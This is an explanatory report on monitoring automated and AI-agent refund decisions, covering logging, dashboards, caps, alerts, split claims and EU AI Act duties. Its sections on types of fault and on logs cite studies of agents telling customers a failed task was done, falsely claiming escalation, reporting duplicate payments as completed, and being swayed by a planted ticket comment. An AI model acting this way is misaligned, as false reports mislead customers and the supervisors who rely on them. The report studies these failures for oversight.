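# Monitoring automated refund decisions: dashboards, anomaly alerts and the errors they miss

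## How software decides refunds and what can go wrong

In an automated refund decision, software grants or refuses a refund without a person approving the case. Online shops automate refunds for returned, damaged and missing goods, and tax offices do the same for overpaid tax. The people still involved are supervisors, who each watch a large number of decisions and can question, stop or reverse them. They rely on monitoring, which *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes as collecting and analysing data from a running system to determine whether it still works as expected.

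A hypothetical online shop uses software to decide 10,000 refund requests a day. The software approves 70% of them (the approval rate), so the shop pays 7,000 refunds a day (the refund volume). At an average of $60 each, these total $420,000 a day (the refund value).

### From request to dispute

A customer of this example shop ordered a black kettle for $36 and received a white one. She opens the chat window and asks for her money back. The software first identifies her and finds the order. It then looks up the policy for that item, since a shop may refuse returns of some goods and deduct a restocking fee on others. It checks her request against the policy, including whether the order is hers, whether the return period is still open and whether the shop has already refunded it. If she qualifies, the software sets the amount, instructs the payment service to send it and tells her what it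 has done. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk around much the same written procedure. It has an easily overlooked rule that the closing message may include only claims that the records support.

Approving a refund and paying it are separate events. The approval is an entry in the shop's database, but the money moves through a bank or card company, sometimes days later, and that transfer can fail even though the refund was approved.

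A customer whose refund the software refused can dispute the decision by complaining to the shop or asking her card issuer to reverse the original charge (a chargeback). A customer who received money she was not owed has little reason to report it. Wrong refusals are therefore much more likely than wrong approvals to lead to complaints, and a shop that judged its software by complaints alone would miss many of the wrong approvals.

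### Rule engines and AI agents

The older way to automate refund decisions is a rule engine, a program that applies written conditions. A rule might approve a refund if delivery was at most 30 days ago, the item is not on the final-sale list and no earlier refund exists. The same data always produce the same answer, and a supervisor can read the rule to find out why. But the engine uses only data in database fields, so it can't take into account a customer's explanation, in her own words, that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour who has since moved away. A mistake in a rule also affects every case that meets its conditions.

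An AI agent works differently. A large language model reads the conversation, chooses which "tools" to call and when, and writes the reply. The tools are functions that look up an order, check eligibility or issue a refund. This design lets the agent handle the case of the neighbour who moved away, but the order of the steps is no longer certain. The refund tool in Mohammadi's simulation pays out even if the agent never called the eligibility check, and Mohammadi notes that real payment services would do the same.

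Companies can now buy agents of this kind ready-made. On 30 November 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced new functions for Amazon Connect Customer, its customer-service product for other companies. In *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, Wheatley (2026) writes that the agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates the return address and issues the refund. It hands over to a person only if the transaction exceeds the company's pre-approved refund limit or needs human judgment. A year earlier, AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) described AI that calculated refund amounts and started returns while guiding a human representative, who still handled each case. AWS says the new version recognises why a customer is calling with more than 90% accuracy, but that figure doesn't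 measure whether the refunds are correct.

Some designs combine the two approaches. *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원* (최, 2026) reports on another AWS feature, in which the AI agent starts a refund by supplying the order number and the reason. A fixed workflow then runs the eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payment in the sequence the company has set, and the agent cannot skip or rearrange these steps.

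Another option is to let the agent decide refunds but run a fixed check before each payment. In a simulated conversation from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer returning a tablet asked for a $989.70 refund to a Mastercard, and the agent agreed. The policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method, in this case a gift card, or to a gift card on the customer's profile. The check blocked the refund and returned the reason to the model, which could then correct the destination. This kind of check catches only violations of the rules written into it.

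### Types of fault

A wrong approval is a refund that the software grants against the policy and the facts of the case, and a wrong refusal is the denial of a refund that they support. Both can come from applying a lesson too broadly. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents that draw on memories of past cases, includes an agent that has memories of giving full refunds for lost parcels and also gives them to customers who signed for their goods. In another scenario, the agent relies on a forum claim that people who return a lot are cheats. It refuses all requests for refunds without returning the item from accounts that send back more than 15% of their orders, including those of honest customers.

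The software can also correctly approve a refund but pay the wrong amount. One of the faults Mohammadi inserted into correct refunds was paying the full order total when the policy required a restocking fee.

Duplicate payments usually start with a lost message. The agent sends a payment request, the connection times out, and the agent cannot tell whether the request failed or only the confirmation did. If it sends the request again and the first one went through, the customer gets the money twice. Looking up the payment before retrying helps only if the first request has already taken effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this with nine recent models across simulated services such as billing and email. The strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes when it had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, but in 56% when the first request was still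 on its way.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on the request that makes the payment service carry it out only once, even if it arrives several times. Offering keys on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% of episodes. Whether a shop is exposed to duplicate refunds depends on its payment service. In Li's simulation, a second refund of the same charge had no effect, but a shop that pays refunds as new transfers lacks that protection. A supervisor also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because in 90% of the episodes with one, the agent reported the task as completed.

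The opposite fault is a refund that the agent promises and the shop never pays. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 4,029 simulated retail conversations with models from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent failed at its task in 895 of them, and in 47% of those failures, or roughly one in ten of all the conversations, it told the customer that the job was done. The tasks included more than refunds.

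Newer models still do this, to very different degrees. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 current models six refund and order tasks, three times each. In one, the customer demanded a refund far above what the agent could offer without approval from the finance department. A reply was wrong if it promised the money or falsely claimed to have passed the request to Finance. Across all six tasks, GPT-6 Astra committed no violations, while Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of its 18 runs. Every task contained a trap, so these figures show what the models can get wrong but are a poor guide to how often they do so in ordinary traffic.

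An agent may also skip the eligibility check and refund a customer who happens to be eligible. The amount and message are both correct, so the fault costs nothing at first, but the next customer may not be eligible.

### Anomaly, error and fraud

An anomaly is a measurement that departs from what past data lead one to expect, whether or not anything is wrong. An error is a decision or payment that conflicts with the policy or the facts, whether or not it looks odd. The two properties are independent, which gives four combinations:

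| | Correct | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual** | The maker recalls a heater, and the shop refunds 900 buyers in one day | A misplaced decimal point turns a $40 refund into $4,000 |
| **Not unusual** | A customer returns unworn shoes after ten days and gets $36 back | A customer claims that a $36 parcel never came and gets the money, although she signed for it |

Alerts on unusual patterns will go off for both the recall and the $4,000 refund in the top row, and someone has to tell the two apart. The $36 refund in the bottom row is a subtle error, which is a wrong decision whose recorded features all fall within the normal range.

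Fraud is a separate matter because it requires a person to deceive the shop on purpose to get money. If the software pays a fraudulent claim, that is also a wrong approval, since the facts did not justify the refund. Refusing the claim is not an error, although the person still attempted fraud. Many wrong approvals go to honest customers who get more than the policy allows.

AI agents give fraudsters a new target. In one task from Sadon and colleagues, a customer's comment on the support ticket falsely claims that a member of staff already agreed to a full refund. An agent that believes the comment will approve the refund. Unlike a broken rule, a fraudster can also adapt to monitoring, and one who learns that the shop reviews refunds over $200 will ask for $190.

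### Approving, monitoring and auditing

People can check refunds at three points, the first of which is before the software pays. Approving each case at this point prevents errors directly, but at three minutes a request, the example shop would need 500 hours of reviewing a day, or more than 60 people working full time. This is why the Amazon product requires prior approval only for refunds above a limit.

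The supervisor monitors decisions as the software makes them. She sees totals, rates and alerts, usually on a dashboard, and steps in when something looks wrong. She can act within minutes, but she rarely knows whether any particular refund was correct. Ordinary technical monitoring does not show this either, because a system can stay online and return valid-looking answers while the quality of its results declines. Naveed and colleagues call this silent failure.

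In an audit, a reviewer re-examines finished decisions, often a random sample, in full against the policy and the evidence. This can settle whether a refund was right, but by then the money has usually been paid out.

Monitoring is popular, but how well it works in practice is less certain. Of 78 publications that present a monitoring approach or tool, Naveed and colleagues found that only nine evaluated it in live operation and another 45 offered no formal evaluation.

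### Refund sizes and a few statistical terms

Most refunds at the example shop are small and a few are very large. Their sizes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the amounts form a bell curve. The mean is $60 but the median is about $36, and about 69% of refunds are below the mean. If the shop required a person to approve every refund over $200, reviewers would see about 310 of the 7,000 refunds each day and the software would pay the rest without review.

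The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. In a bell curve, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. This rule does not hold for refund amounts, whose standard deviation is about $79, because one standard deviation below the mean would be a refund of minus $19. It does hold for the logarithms of the amounts, which, converted back into dollars, means that two thirds of refunds are between about $13 and $99.

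The remaining terms describe how well alerts work. Suppose 100 of the day's 7,000 refunds are wrong approvals, and the monitoring system sends alerts on 50 refunds, 20 of which are wrong approvals. The other 30 alerts are false alarms. The 80 wrong approvals that raised no alert are misses. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real error, here 20 out of 50, or 40%.

Precision, the share of alerts that are right, depends heavily on how rare errors are. Mohammadi had a language model judge simulated refund cases from only the customer's request and the final reply, and the model flagged 33 of 100 correct cases. If 5% of real cases were faulty, only about 9% of its alerts would be right. The same model flagged none of those 100 cases when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. But 100 cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, and at that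 rate, with 5% of cases faulty, nearly half of its alerts would be false.

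## What supervisors can see in a live dashboard

A dashboard shows figures and charts built from stored records, so a supervisor can see only what the software recorded in its log while it was deciding. The log also largely determines what she can find out later.

### What each decision must leave behind

For the customer who received a white kettle instead of a black one, a complete record would look like this:

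| Field | Kettle case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Her message, her photo, the order number | What did she ask for, and why? |
| Evidence | The order entry and the photo, copied at the time | Which facts did the software use? |
| Policy version | Returns policy of 1 October | Which rules did it apply? |
| Tool calls | Order lookup, eligibility check, refund, each with its inputs and result | Did the check run before the payment? |
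| Amount | $36, no restocking fee | Was the sum right? |
| Account paid | The card she had paid with | Did the money go to the right place? |
| Software version | The model, its instructions and the rule set | Which other cases ran on the same version? |
| Time | Request 14:02, approval 14:04, payment confirmed two days later | What happened in which order? |

Each missing field leaves some later question unanswered. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, and an auditor then finds a refund for an item returned on day 20. The decision date does not show whether the approval was wrong, because orders placed before the change may keep the old terms, and the software may have kept using the old policy for a few hours after it. The auditor needs to know which version of the policy the software applied.

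The log has to store a copy of the evidence, not a link, because the linked page may change. If a courier's tracking page showed "in transit" when the software approved the refund but shows "delivered" today, an auditor who follows the link will mistake a reasonable decision for an error. The log also has to record the account paid. In the simulated tablet return from *LedgerAgent*, the amount was correct and only the destination broke the policy, so a log without that field would not have shown the violation.

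Tool calls are the part of an AI agent's record that people most easily leave out, because the conversation seems complete without them. Naveed and colleagues note that the final response alone can hide loops, invalid inputs, half-finished tasks and correct answers reached through an unsafe action. For example, an agent that skips the eligibility check can still write a flawless reply. The skipped check is visible only as a missing entry in a trace, which links every step of one case in order.

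The tools should write these entries themselves. An agent's own summary is weak evidence, as the unreported duplicates in Li's tests showed.

The shop also can't skip the record and run the case again later. An engineer can repeat a rule engine's decision by reloading the old rules, but an AI agent may produce different results when given the same task twice, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

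### One refund, several logs

The fields in the table are rarely stored in one system. The chat system holds the customer's message, the warehouse holds the return scan, the agent's supplier may hold the record of the agent's steps, and the payment service holds the transfer. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. According to a paper they cite, when many agents work at once, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

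Using the same refund number for each refund in every log solves much of this. Suppose the example shop's software records 7,000 approvals in a day and the payment service records 7,000 transfers. The totals agree, but 40 customers have received nothing and another 40 have received their money twice. Only a program that matches approvals to transfers one by one will find these 80 cases.

A shop that buys a ready-made agent also depends on the seller to report changes. If the seller changed the model last night, the shop may not learn of it, and the software version in its own log will be wrong. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about the pace of vendors' releases and about how little they could see of other companies' applications. Activity logs can also contain personal data that the seller may not legally share without consent. The example shop has the same problem with its own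 logs, since six months of full records would cover about 1.8 million requests, with names, photos and payment details.

The NIST report lists problems that practitioners named but does not measure how common they are. It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The attendees were 33 federal agency staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are near-verbatim.

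### The main views

The live stream lists decisions as the software makes them. At the example shop, a new line appears about every nine seconds. A full review takes three minutes, during which another 20 lines arrive, so no one can review every decision. Supervisors can use the stream to confirm that decisions are still coming in and to notice crude faults, such as thirty identical refunds in a row.

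*Review queue.* The queue shows the cases that the software passed to a person. If the shop refers every refund over $200, the queue receives about 310 cases a day, which is more than 15 hours of work. A $36 refund that the software approved by mistake never appears there, because it did not meet the referral rule. An empty queue may mean that the reviewers have finished or that the referral rule has stopped working.

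A dashboard can show supervisors totals and rates. *Monitor risk performance* (2021), by Adyen, which processes payments for shops, describes a "Refund activity" tab that gives the number and value of refunded transactions, the average refund and the number of refunded transactions that customers also disputed. The last figure is valuable because a customer who gets both a refund from the shop and a chargeback from her bank has been paid twice for the same purchase.

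The tab's key figures do not include refused requests. Adyen handles the payments and the shop's own software handles the requests, so the supervisor cannot work out the approval rate from this screen. Suppose daily refunds at the example shop rise from 7,000 to 7,700. If customers sent 11,000 requests and the software approved the usual 70%, the shop had a busy day. If they sent the usual 10,000, the approval rate rose to 77% and something may have broken. The payment data look the same in both cases, so the supervisor needs the total number of requests to tell them apart.

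Supervisors should also read the definitions of the figures on a dashboard. Adyen defines its "Median days to refund" as the average number of days. If nine refunds take two days each and a tenth takes 32, the median is two days but the average is five. A supervisor who reads that average as a median will think a typical customer waits five days instead of two.

*Breakdowns.* A total can hide a fault that affects only some cases. Suppose the example shop tries out a new software version on a tenth of its requests, and that version approves 85% of them instead of 70%. The overall approval rate rises only to 71.5%, which few people would notice, but a breakdown by version would show the gap of 15 percentage points. Adyen's documentation mentions breakdowns by store, payment method and country or region, plus a list of the shoppers who cost the most in refunds. These are good for finding a troublesome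 branch or a serial returner. Breakdowns by software version, policy version, product and reason for the request are useful for finding a fault in the software, but the shop has to record those details itself.

From any of the other views, a supervisor should be able to open the full record of a single refund. For an AI agent, that record is the trace. Naveed and colleagues give the example of Arize Phoenix, an open-source tool that traces the agent's information lookups, generated text and tool calls. A supervisor can use it to see, for example, that the agent looked up the order, skipped the eligibility check and issued the refund. Reading logs and traces is slow, and in the sources they reviewed, people still do most of it, while software does most of the detecting and alerting.

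### How live is "real time"?

NICE, which makes software for call and chat centres, offers operations managers an anomaly panel at the top of one screen. According to NICE's *Monitoring Anomalies*, the panel highlights the previous day's anomalies in six measures, including the number of contacts handled, average handling time, customer sentiment and resolution rate. For each anomaly, the manager can see the expected range, how far the actual value fell outside it, and the three teams, skills or contact reasons that contributed most. The history graph leaves out weekends by default.

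None of the six measures is about refunds. A day's delay does little harm when tracking a slow decline in customer sentiment, but a refund panel on the same schedule would be slow to reveal a serious fault. If a fault at nine on Monday morning made the example shop start paying every refund twice, and the supervisor opened the panel at nine on Tuesday, $420,000 in duplicate payments would already have gone out.

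Naveed and colleagues distinguish real-time monitoring, which runs continuously as data come in, from scheduled monitoring, which reviews accumulated data at intervals. They treat neither as more advanced. The right choice depends on how quickly the evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be and how much judgment the case needs. Many systems combine the two.

A dashboard that refreshes every second can still show old data, because its sources may update less often. One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" If approvals reach the dashboard immediately but refusals arrive in an hourly batch, the approval rate for the past hour will read 100% just before each batch. A simple remedy is to show the time of the latest record from each source next to every figure.

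Supervisors wait longest to learn whether a decision was correct. The dashboard may show what the software decided within seconds, but it may be months before anyone knows if the decision was right. A dispute can take weeks to reach the shop, and payment networks allow for this delay in their statistics. According to Adyen, the card network Pulse calculates the fraud chargeback rate for April from payments made in February. That figure concerns purchases, but a shop that learns of its wrong refusals from chargebacks faces a similar wait.

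### Seeing, understanding and intervening

Suppose that at noon on a Saturday, the courier's data feed to the example shop stops sending delivery confirmations. The shop gets 2,000 claims for missing parcels a day and normally approves 70% of them. With the feed down, the agent finds no proof of delivery for any parcel and approves 95%, which adds 500 refunds, or $30,000, a day.

The supervisor sees the line climb that afternoon but can't tell why. The courier may have lost a lorryload of parcels, in which case the refunds are correct, but her dashboard doesn't show the courier's feed. She also can't stop the payments, because her account is read-only and the engineer who could stop them is away until Monday. By noon on Monday, the shop has paid out $60,000 in extra refunds.

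Her difficulty in understanding the rise is a common one. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers:

- the incoming data
- the model
- the agent's steps and tools
- the servers
- the business process that uses the results

A fault in one layer often shows up in another, as when a broken courier feed causes extra refunds. None of the 94 sources in their review monitors all five layers, and only eight cover four. A supervisor tracing a problem across layers will usually need more than one tool and help from someone who knows the other systems.

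NICE warns that an anomaly is not necessarily bad, but its display colours can also make a harmful one look good. It colours an unexpectedly high resolution rate green, because managers normally want problems solved, and does the same for high customer sentiment. An agent that refunds everyone who asks would probably raise both, so the supervisor would see two green arrows while the shop was giving money away.

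Intervening requires a control, such as a button that pauses payments, and someone with permission to use it. The figures and charts that Adyen documents for its refund tab let a supervisor track and analyse refunds but not stop them. Participants in NIST's workshops asked who can act on a finding and said it was unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It says oversight depends on a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. The example shop lacked most of these on that Saturday, so a better chart would not have helped it much.

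### The evidence that monitoring tools work

Sellers of monitoring tools promise a great deal, and there is little independent evidence to compare with their promises. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources from 2017 to 2026, of which 37 were academic and 57 were "gray literature", mostly the websites of tools. Sixteen report on practice and its difficulties. The other 78 present an approach or a tool, and they divide as follows:

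| Evaluation | Sources |
|---|---|
| None, only claims about use in production | 45 |
| Tests on stored datasets | 22 |
| Studies with users in a controlled setting | 2 |
| Live operation | 9 |

Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 are gray literature. Some give usage figures. One maker states that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another that it has monitored over 10 billion model outputs. These figures show that a tool is popular and can handle a heavy load, but not how many faults its users caught.

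The tests on stored data are more informative because they can measure whether a monitor detects known failures, but they don't include supervisors. Only two of the 78 sources report a study with users, so there is very little evidence on whether people using these dashboards notice faults sooner or understand them better. The gap is widest for the newest systems, and all of the review's coverage of how well agents carry out their tasks comes from gray literature.

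Rao and colleagues found a similar gap. Of their six categories of monitoring, "human factors", which covers how people and the system interact, has the longest list of unsolved problems. It also took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers, which the NIST team reads as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Workshop participants thought that organisations make too little use of the data they already collect about how people use their systems. They also doubted that pop-up surveys would fill the gap, because most people ignore them and those who answer are the unhappy ones. Such surveys would also miss wrongly approved refunds, just as complaints do.

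Neither publication shows that dashboards fail, and the example shop's supervisor plainly does better with a count of all requests than without one. But nobody has measured well how many wrong refunds a given dashboard helps a real supervisor catch.

### Legal duties

In the European Union, the AI Act will make logging and human oversight compulsory for some uses of AI. It sorts AI systems by risk and puts its strictest duties, short of outright bans, on those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the organisations that use such systems, which the law calls deployers, must do:

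- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions
- suspend its use, and inform the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it presents a risk
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as they control them, for at least six months
- tell people that they are subject to the system, if it makes or helps to make decisions about them in one of the listed fields.

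This standard requires authority, so the supervisor who could only read the figures on that Saturday would not meet it, however good her screen was. Six months is only the minimum for keeping evidence, because the period has to suit the purpose of the system. A public body that may reopen a decision after two years would have good reason to keep the evidence that long.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that delayed them entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that EU safety law regulates.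 The preamble of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the reasons for the delay as late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. By October 2026, only one of the expected standards had appeared.

The AI Act's high-risk rules will usually not cover an ordinary shop refund, even after 2027. The Act treats a system as high-risk only if it falls into one of the listed fields or is part of a regulated product. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the listed fields include exams, recruitment, border control and certain uses that govern access to essential private and public services, such as credit scoring for loans. Deciding whether to refund $36 for a kettle does not govern access to an essential service. The shop may still have duties under consumer and data protection law. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*,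 from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the amendment did not postpone the AI Act's transparency duties for providers of AI systems that interact directly with people. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2026, so a customer who asks an AI agent for a refund should be able to learn that she is not writing to a person.

The Commission uses an application for a public benefit as an example of a decision where people may find it hard to tell whether AI has treated them unfairly. A tax office that returns overpaid tax is not obviously granting a benefit. The case for treating its AI system as high-risk is much stronger if the system decides which families qualify for a tax credit that they live on. But a public decision does not automatically count as high-risk. The amending law mentions tools that assess applications for public permits and licences when it discusses bias in AI systems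 outside the high-risk class, and it notes that bias in these tools can effectively prevent some groups from using public services.

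## Large amounts and other signals in a single refund

Before the shop pays a refund, its software can compare it with a fixed limit, the order and earlier refunds. These checks can stop a single bad payment that would barely change the day's totals. Each check also flags some honest customers.

| Signal | A fault it catches | An honest case that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Large amount | A misplaced decimal point turns $40 into $4,000 | A customer returns a $900 sofa |
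| More than the customer paid for the order | The software refunds ten kettles instead of one | The shop adds $8 for return postage to a $36 refund |
| No matching order | A fraudster asks for money back on goods he never bought | Someone returns a gift without the receipt |
| Earlier refund for the same order | The agent repeats a payment after a lost confirmation | A customer bought two identical kettles and sends them back a day apart |
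| Payment to a different account | A thief takes over a customer's login and enters his own card | The customer's old card has expired |
| Repeat claims from one customer or device | One person reports parcel after parcel as missing | Someone keeps stealing parcels from the hallway of a student house |

The first two signals catch different mistakes. If a fault multiplied every refund at the example shop by 100, about 98% would exceed $500, but only 38% would if it multiplied them by ten, because most of the shop's refunds are under $50. Comparing the refund with the price paid catches both mistakes whenever the customer was due a full refund. Neither signal catches a full refund when the software should have deducted a restocking fee, because most correct refunds are also for the full price.

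Payment companies call a refund that isn't linked to a purchase an "unreferenced refund", and Adyen describes these as one of the most lucrative targets for fraudsters. In one scheme, a caller pretending to be from the company's IT department has a cashier run a test transaction and then "refund" it to the caller's own card. A supervisor using Adyen's refund tab can choose whether to include unreferenced refunds from in-person sales, and leaving them out would hide some of the riskiest refunds.

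The card network Visa (2022) described thieves who break into a shop's payment system and start a refund there without any purchase. The shop's refund software never handles such a request, so besides checking approvals, the shop has to match outgoing payments to orders.

Card networks have not always pushed shops to make this link. Visa's *New Purchase Return Authorization Message* (2019) told shops they did not need to match a refund to the original purchase request. By January 2026, Visa was recommending that refund messages in Europe include the purchase's transaction identifier, according to *Visa reminder on refund best practices* (2026), a notice from the payment company Checkout.com. Shops that leave it out may have to pay a fee.

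Visa also recommends asking customers for their card details and checking that the card is the one they paid with. The stated purpose is to avoid failed refunds to outdated accounts, which suggests that mismatches are often innocent. Visa allows a refund to another Visa account if the original is no longer available or valid. One of Mastercard's warning signs is a pattern across several returns, in which a customer regularly returns goods but never uses the original payment method.

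Counting claims per customer works only if the shop can recognise the customer. Retail TouchPoints' *What the 2025 Holiday Return Season Revealed about Retail's Fraud Problem* points out that one person may return items bought under different accounts or payment methods. A shop can link accounts that share a device or a delivery address, but this also links family members who share a tablet. A match is therefore a reason to review the refund, not to refuse it. The agent in *MemEvoBench* that refused frequent returners treated their return history as proof.

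### Caps and alerts

A cap, such as Amazon's pre-approved refund limit, blocks any payment above a set amount until a person approves it. An alert notifies the supervisor of such a payment but lets it go ahead.

A cap makes honest customers wait, while an alert is useful only if someone reads it in time. If the software sends $4,000 by instant transfer at three in the morning and the supervisor arrives at nine, she will read the alert after the money has gone. A cap would have stopped the transfer without anyone being awake.

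A shop can use both an alert and a cap. Suppose the example shop sends an alert for refunds above $500 and caps refunds at $2,000. The cap stops the $4,000 mistake and delays only about three ordinary refunds every two weeks. A cap also suits checks with a clear answer, such as whether total refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid for it, as long as the shop allows for extras like postage. A weak hint, such as a new device, is better used to trigger an alert.

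Neither limit caps the total amount refunded. A fault that issues 1,000 refunds of $499 stays below both limits, so detecting it requires counting refunds over time.

### The example shop with a $500 threshold

Lowering the alert threshold covers more of the money but creates more work:

| Threshold | Refunds above it each day | Value of those refunds | Review time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
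| $500 | 31 (0.44%) | $22,000 (5%) | 1.5 hours |
| $200 | 310 (4.4%) | $101,000 (24%) | 15.5 hours |

With a threshold of $500, one person can check every alert in a morning, but 95% of the refund value falls below the threshold. Lowering it to $200 takes ten times as much work and covers less than five times as much money, because the added refunds average about $280, while those above $500 average about $720. To cover half of the refund value, the shop would have to set the threshold near $100 and review about 1,090 refunds a day, which would take 55 hours.

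The threshold is also a poor way to find errors. Suppose again that 100 of the day's refunds are wrong approvals, and that they make up the same share of refunds at every size. The $500 threshold would catch one of them roughly every two days, and the $200 threshold four or five a day. Precision would be 1.4% in both cases, no better than picking refunds at random. Reviewing the large refunds is still more useful than reviewing random ones, because a wrong approval above $500 costs the shop about twelve times as much as the average one. Precision improves if the fault itself inflates the amounts, as a misplaced decimal point does.

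### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 the US bank Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a screen for possible sanctions violations had blocked four payments, totaling $280, to the client's escrow account in Brazil in mid-March. The bank quickly cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used backup program. The program's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

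A second official, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error, and the bank processed the credit at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after the credit posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its controls would have prevented that.

Even a trillion-dollar cap would have rejected the entry immediately and stopped the mistake a day earlier. An alert would have been less certain to work, because two people looked at the transaction and let it through, and a warning to either of them would have relied on the same attention. A cap also has to cover every way of entering a payment. If Citigroup had put one only on its usual screen, payments entered through the backup program would have bypassed it.

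A smaller error would have been harder to catch. If the employee had entered $2,800, no general cap at a large bank would have been low enough to block it. To catch the error, the program would have had to compare the new entry with the four original payments, as a shop compares a refund with the order.

Citigroup had 13 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and ten in 2024, according to an internal report. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody knows how common they are across the industry. In the same month as the $81 trillion credit, a copying error at Citigroup's wealth division almost put $6 billion into a client's account. Staff found the error the next business day. The Standard's *Citi copy paste error almost sent US6 billion to wealth account* reports that the bank has since set up a companywide tool to help vet large, anomalous payments.

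### Splitting a claim

Someone who knows the threshold can stay below it by splitting one claim into several. Suppose a customer of the example shop orders six chairs at $150 each, receives them all and wants to claim they never came. A single $900 claim would raise an alert at the $500 threshold, so she reports two chairs missing on Monday, two on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. Each claim is for $300, and none raises an alert.

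Banks have dealt with this for decades. In the United States they must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they add up what one person pays in or takes out during a business day. Splitting a sum to avoid the report is illegal. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued by four banking regulators and FinCEN, the US agency that fights financial crime, says that a transaction at or near $10,000 is not enough by itself to require a report of suspicious activity. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the rule.

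The same caution applies to refunds just under a shop's threshold. Given the example shop's usual range of amounts, about 11 refunds a day fall between $450 and $500 by chance.

The shop can fix this by applying the threshold to the total refunded on each order. This would catch the chair claims, since the second brings the total to $600. If the customer had bought the chairs in three separate orders, the shop would have to add up her refunds across orders and choose a period to cover. A one-day period would miss claims made on successive days. For this reason, FinCEN's definition of illegal splitting covers transactions on several days and at several banks, although the reporting rule itself adds up transactions only within a single business day.

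Longer windows and wider groups catch more splitting but cause more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the day's refunds go to customers who already had one other refund in the past week. If the two amounts are unrelated, about five pairs will total more than $500 even though neither refund exceeds $500 alone. The real number is probably higher, because people who return one expensive item often return others. For example, someone who orders a $280 coat in three sizes and keeps one gets $560 back.

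The US Army's rules for employees' purchasing cards, *14-5. Split Purchases*, give examples of honest purchases that look split. In one, a cardholder with a $10,000 limit places a $4,000 order in the morning. In the afternoon he receives a new request for $8,000 of goods from the same supplier and orders those too. The total is over the limit, but he did not split a purchase, because he did not know about the second request when he placed the first order. A program that adds up the day's purchases would still flag him because it has no record of what he knew.

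It is uncertain how many such alerts are correct. The *Purchasing Card Program Performance Audit* (2025) by the Prince George's County Office of Audits and Investigations lists 123 possible split purchases in one year in the Maryland county, where cards had a $5,000 limit. The auditors reviewed 13 of them and concluded that employees had split all 13 to get around the limit. If they picked those 13 at random, probably at least four in five of the 123 were split for that reason. But they selected other samples in the same audit by judgment, and if they did so here, they may have started with the most suspicious cases.

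Some splits are easy to recognise. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that a school district's auditors found two purchases of air filters on the same day, each for $1,948.80, on a card with a $2,000 limit.

Checking the alerts takes work even when the rule is simple. The Louisiana Division of Administration's *Works Reports* tells staff how to list cardholders who went over their limit with one supplier in one day, then discuss every listed transaction with them. A shop should expect lower precision than the Maryland audit suggests. Employees know their card limits, but most customers don't know a shop's refund threshold, so fewer of the large totals will be deliberate.

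### Which signals shops use and how accurate they are

Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed 1,278 people who handle payments and fraud for online merchants in 37 countries in late 2025. Refund and policy abuse was the most common type of fraud, reported by 41%, and 61% said it had increased over the past year. When asked what form it took, 52% named false claims that goods had not arrived, and more than a third named late returns, returns of used, damaged or incorrect items, and tampering with delivery tracking.

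An amount threshold does little against most of these. Checking the return date catches late returns, and counting earlier claims may catch someone who repeatedly reports missing parcels. None of the six signals shows whether a photo of a broken lamp is genuine.

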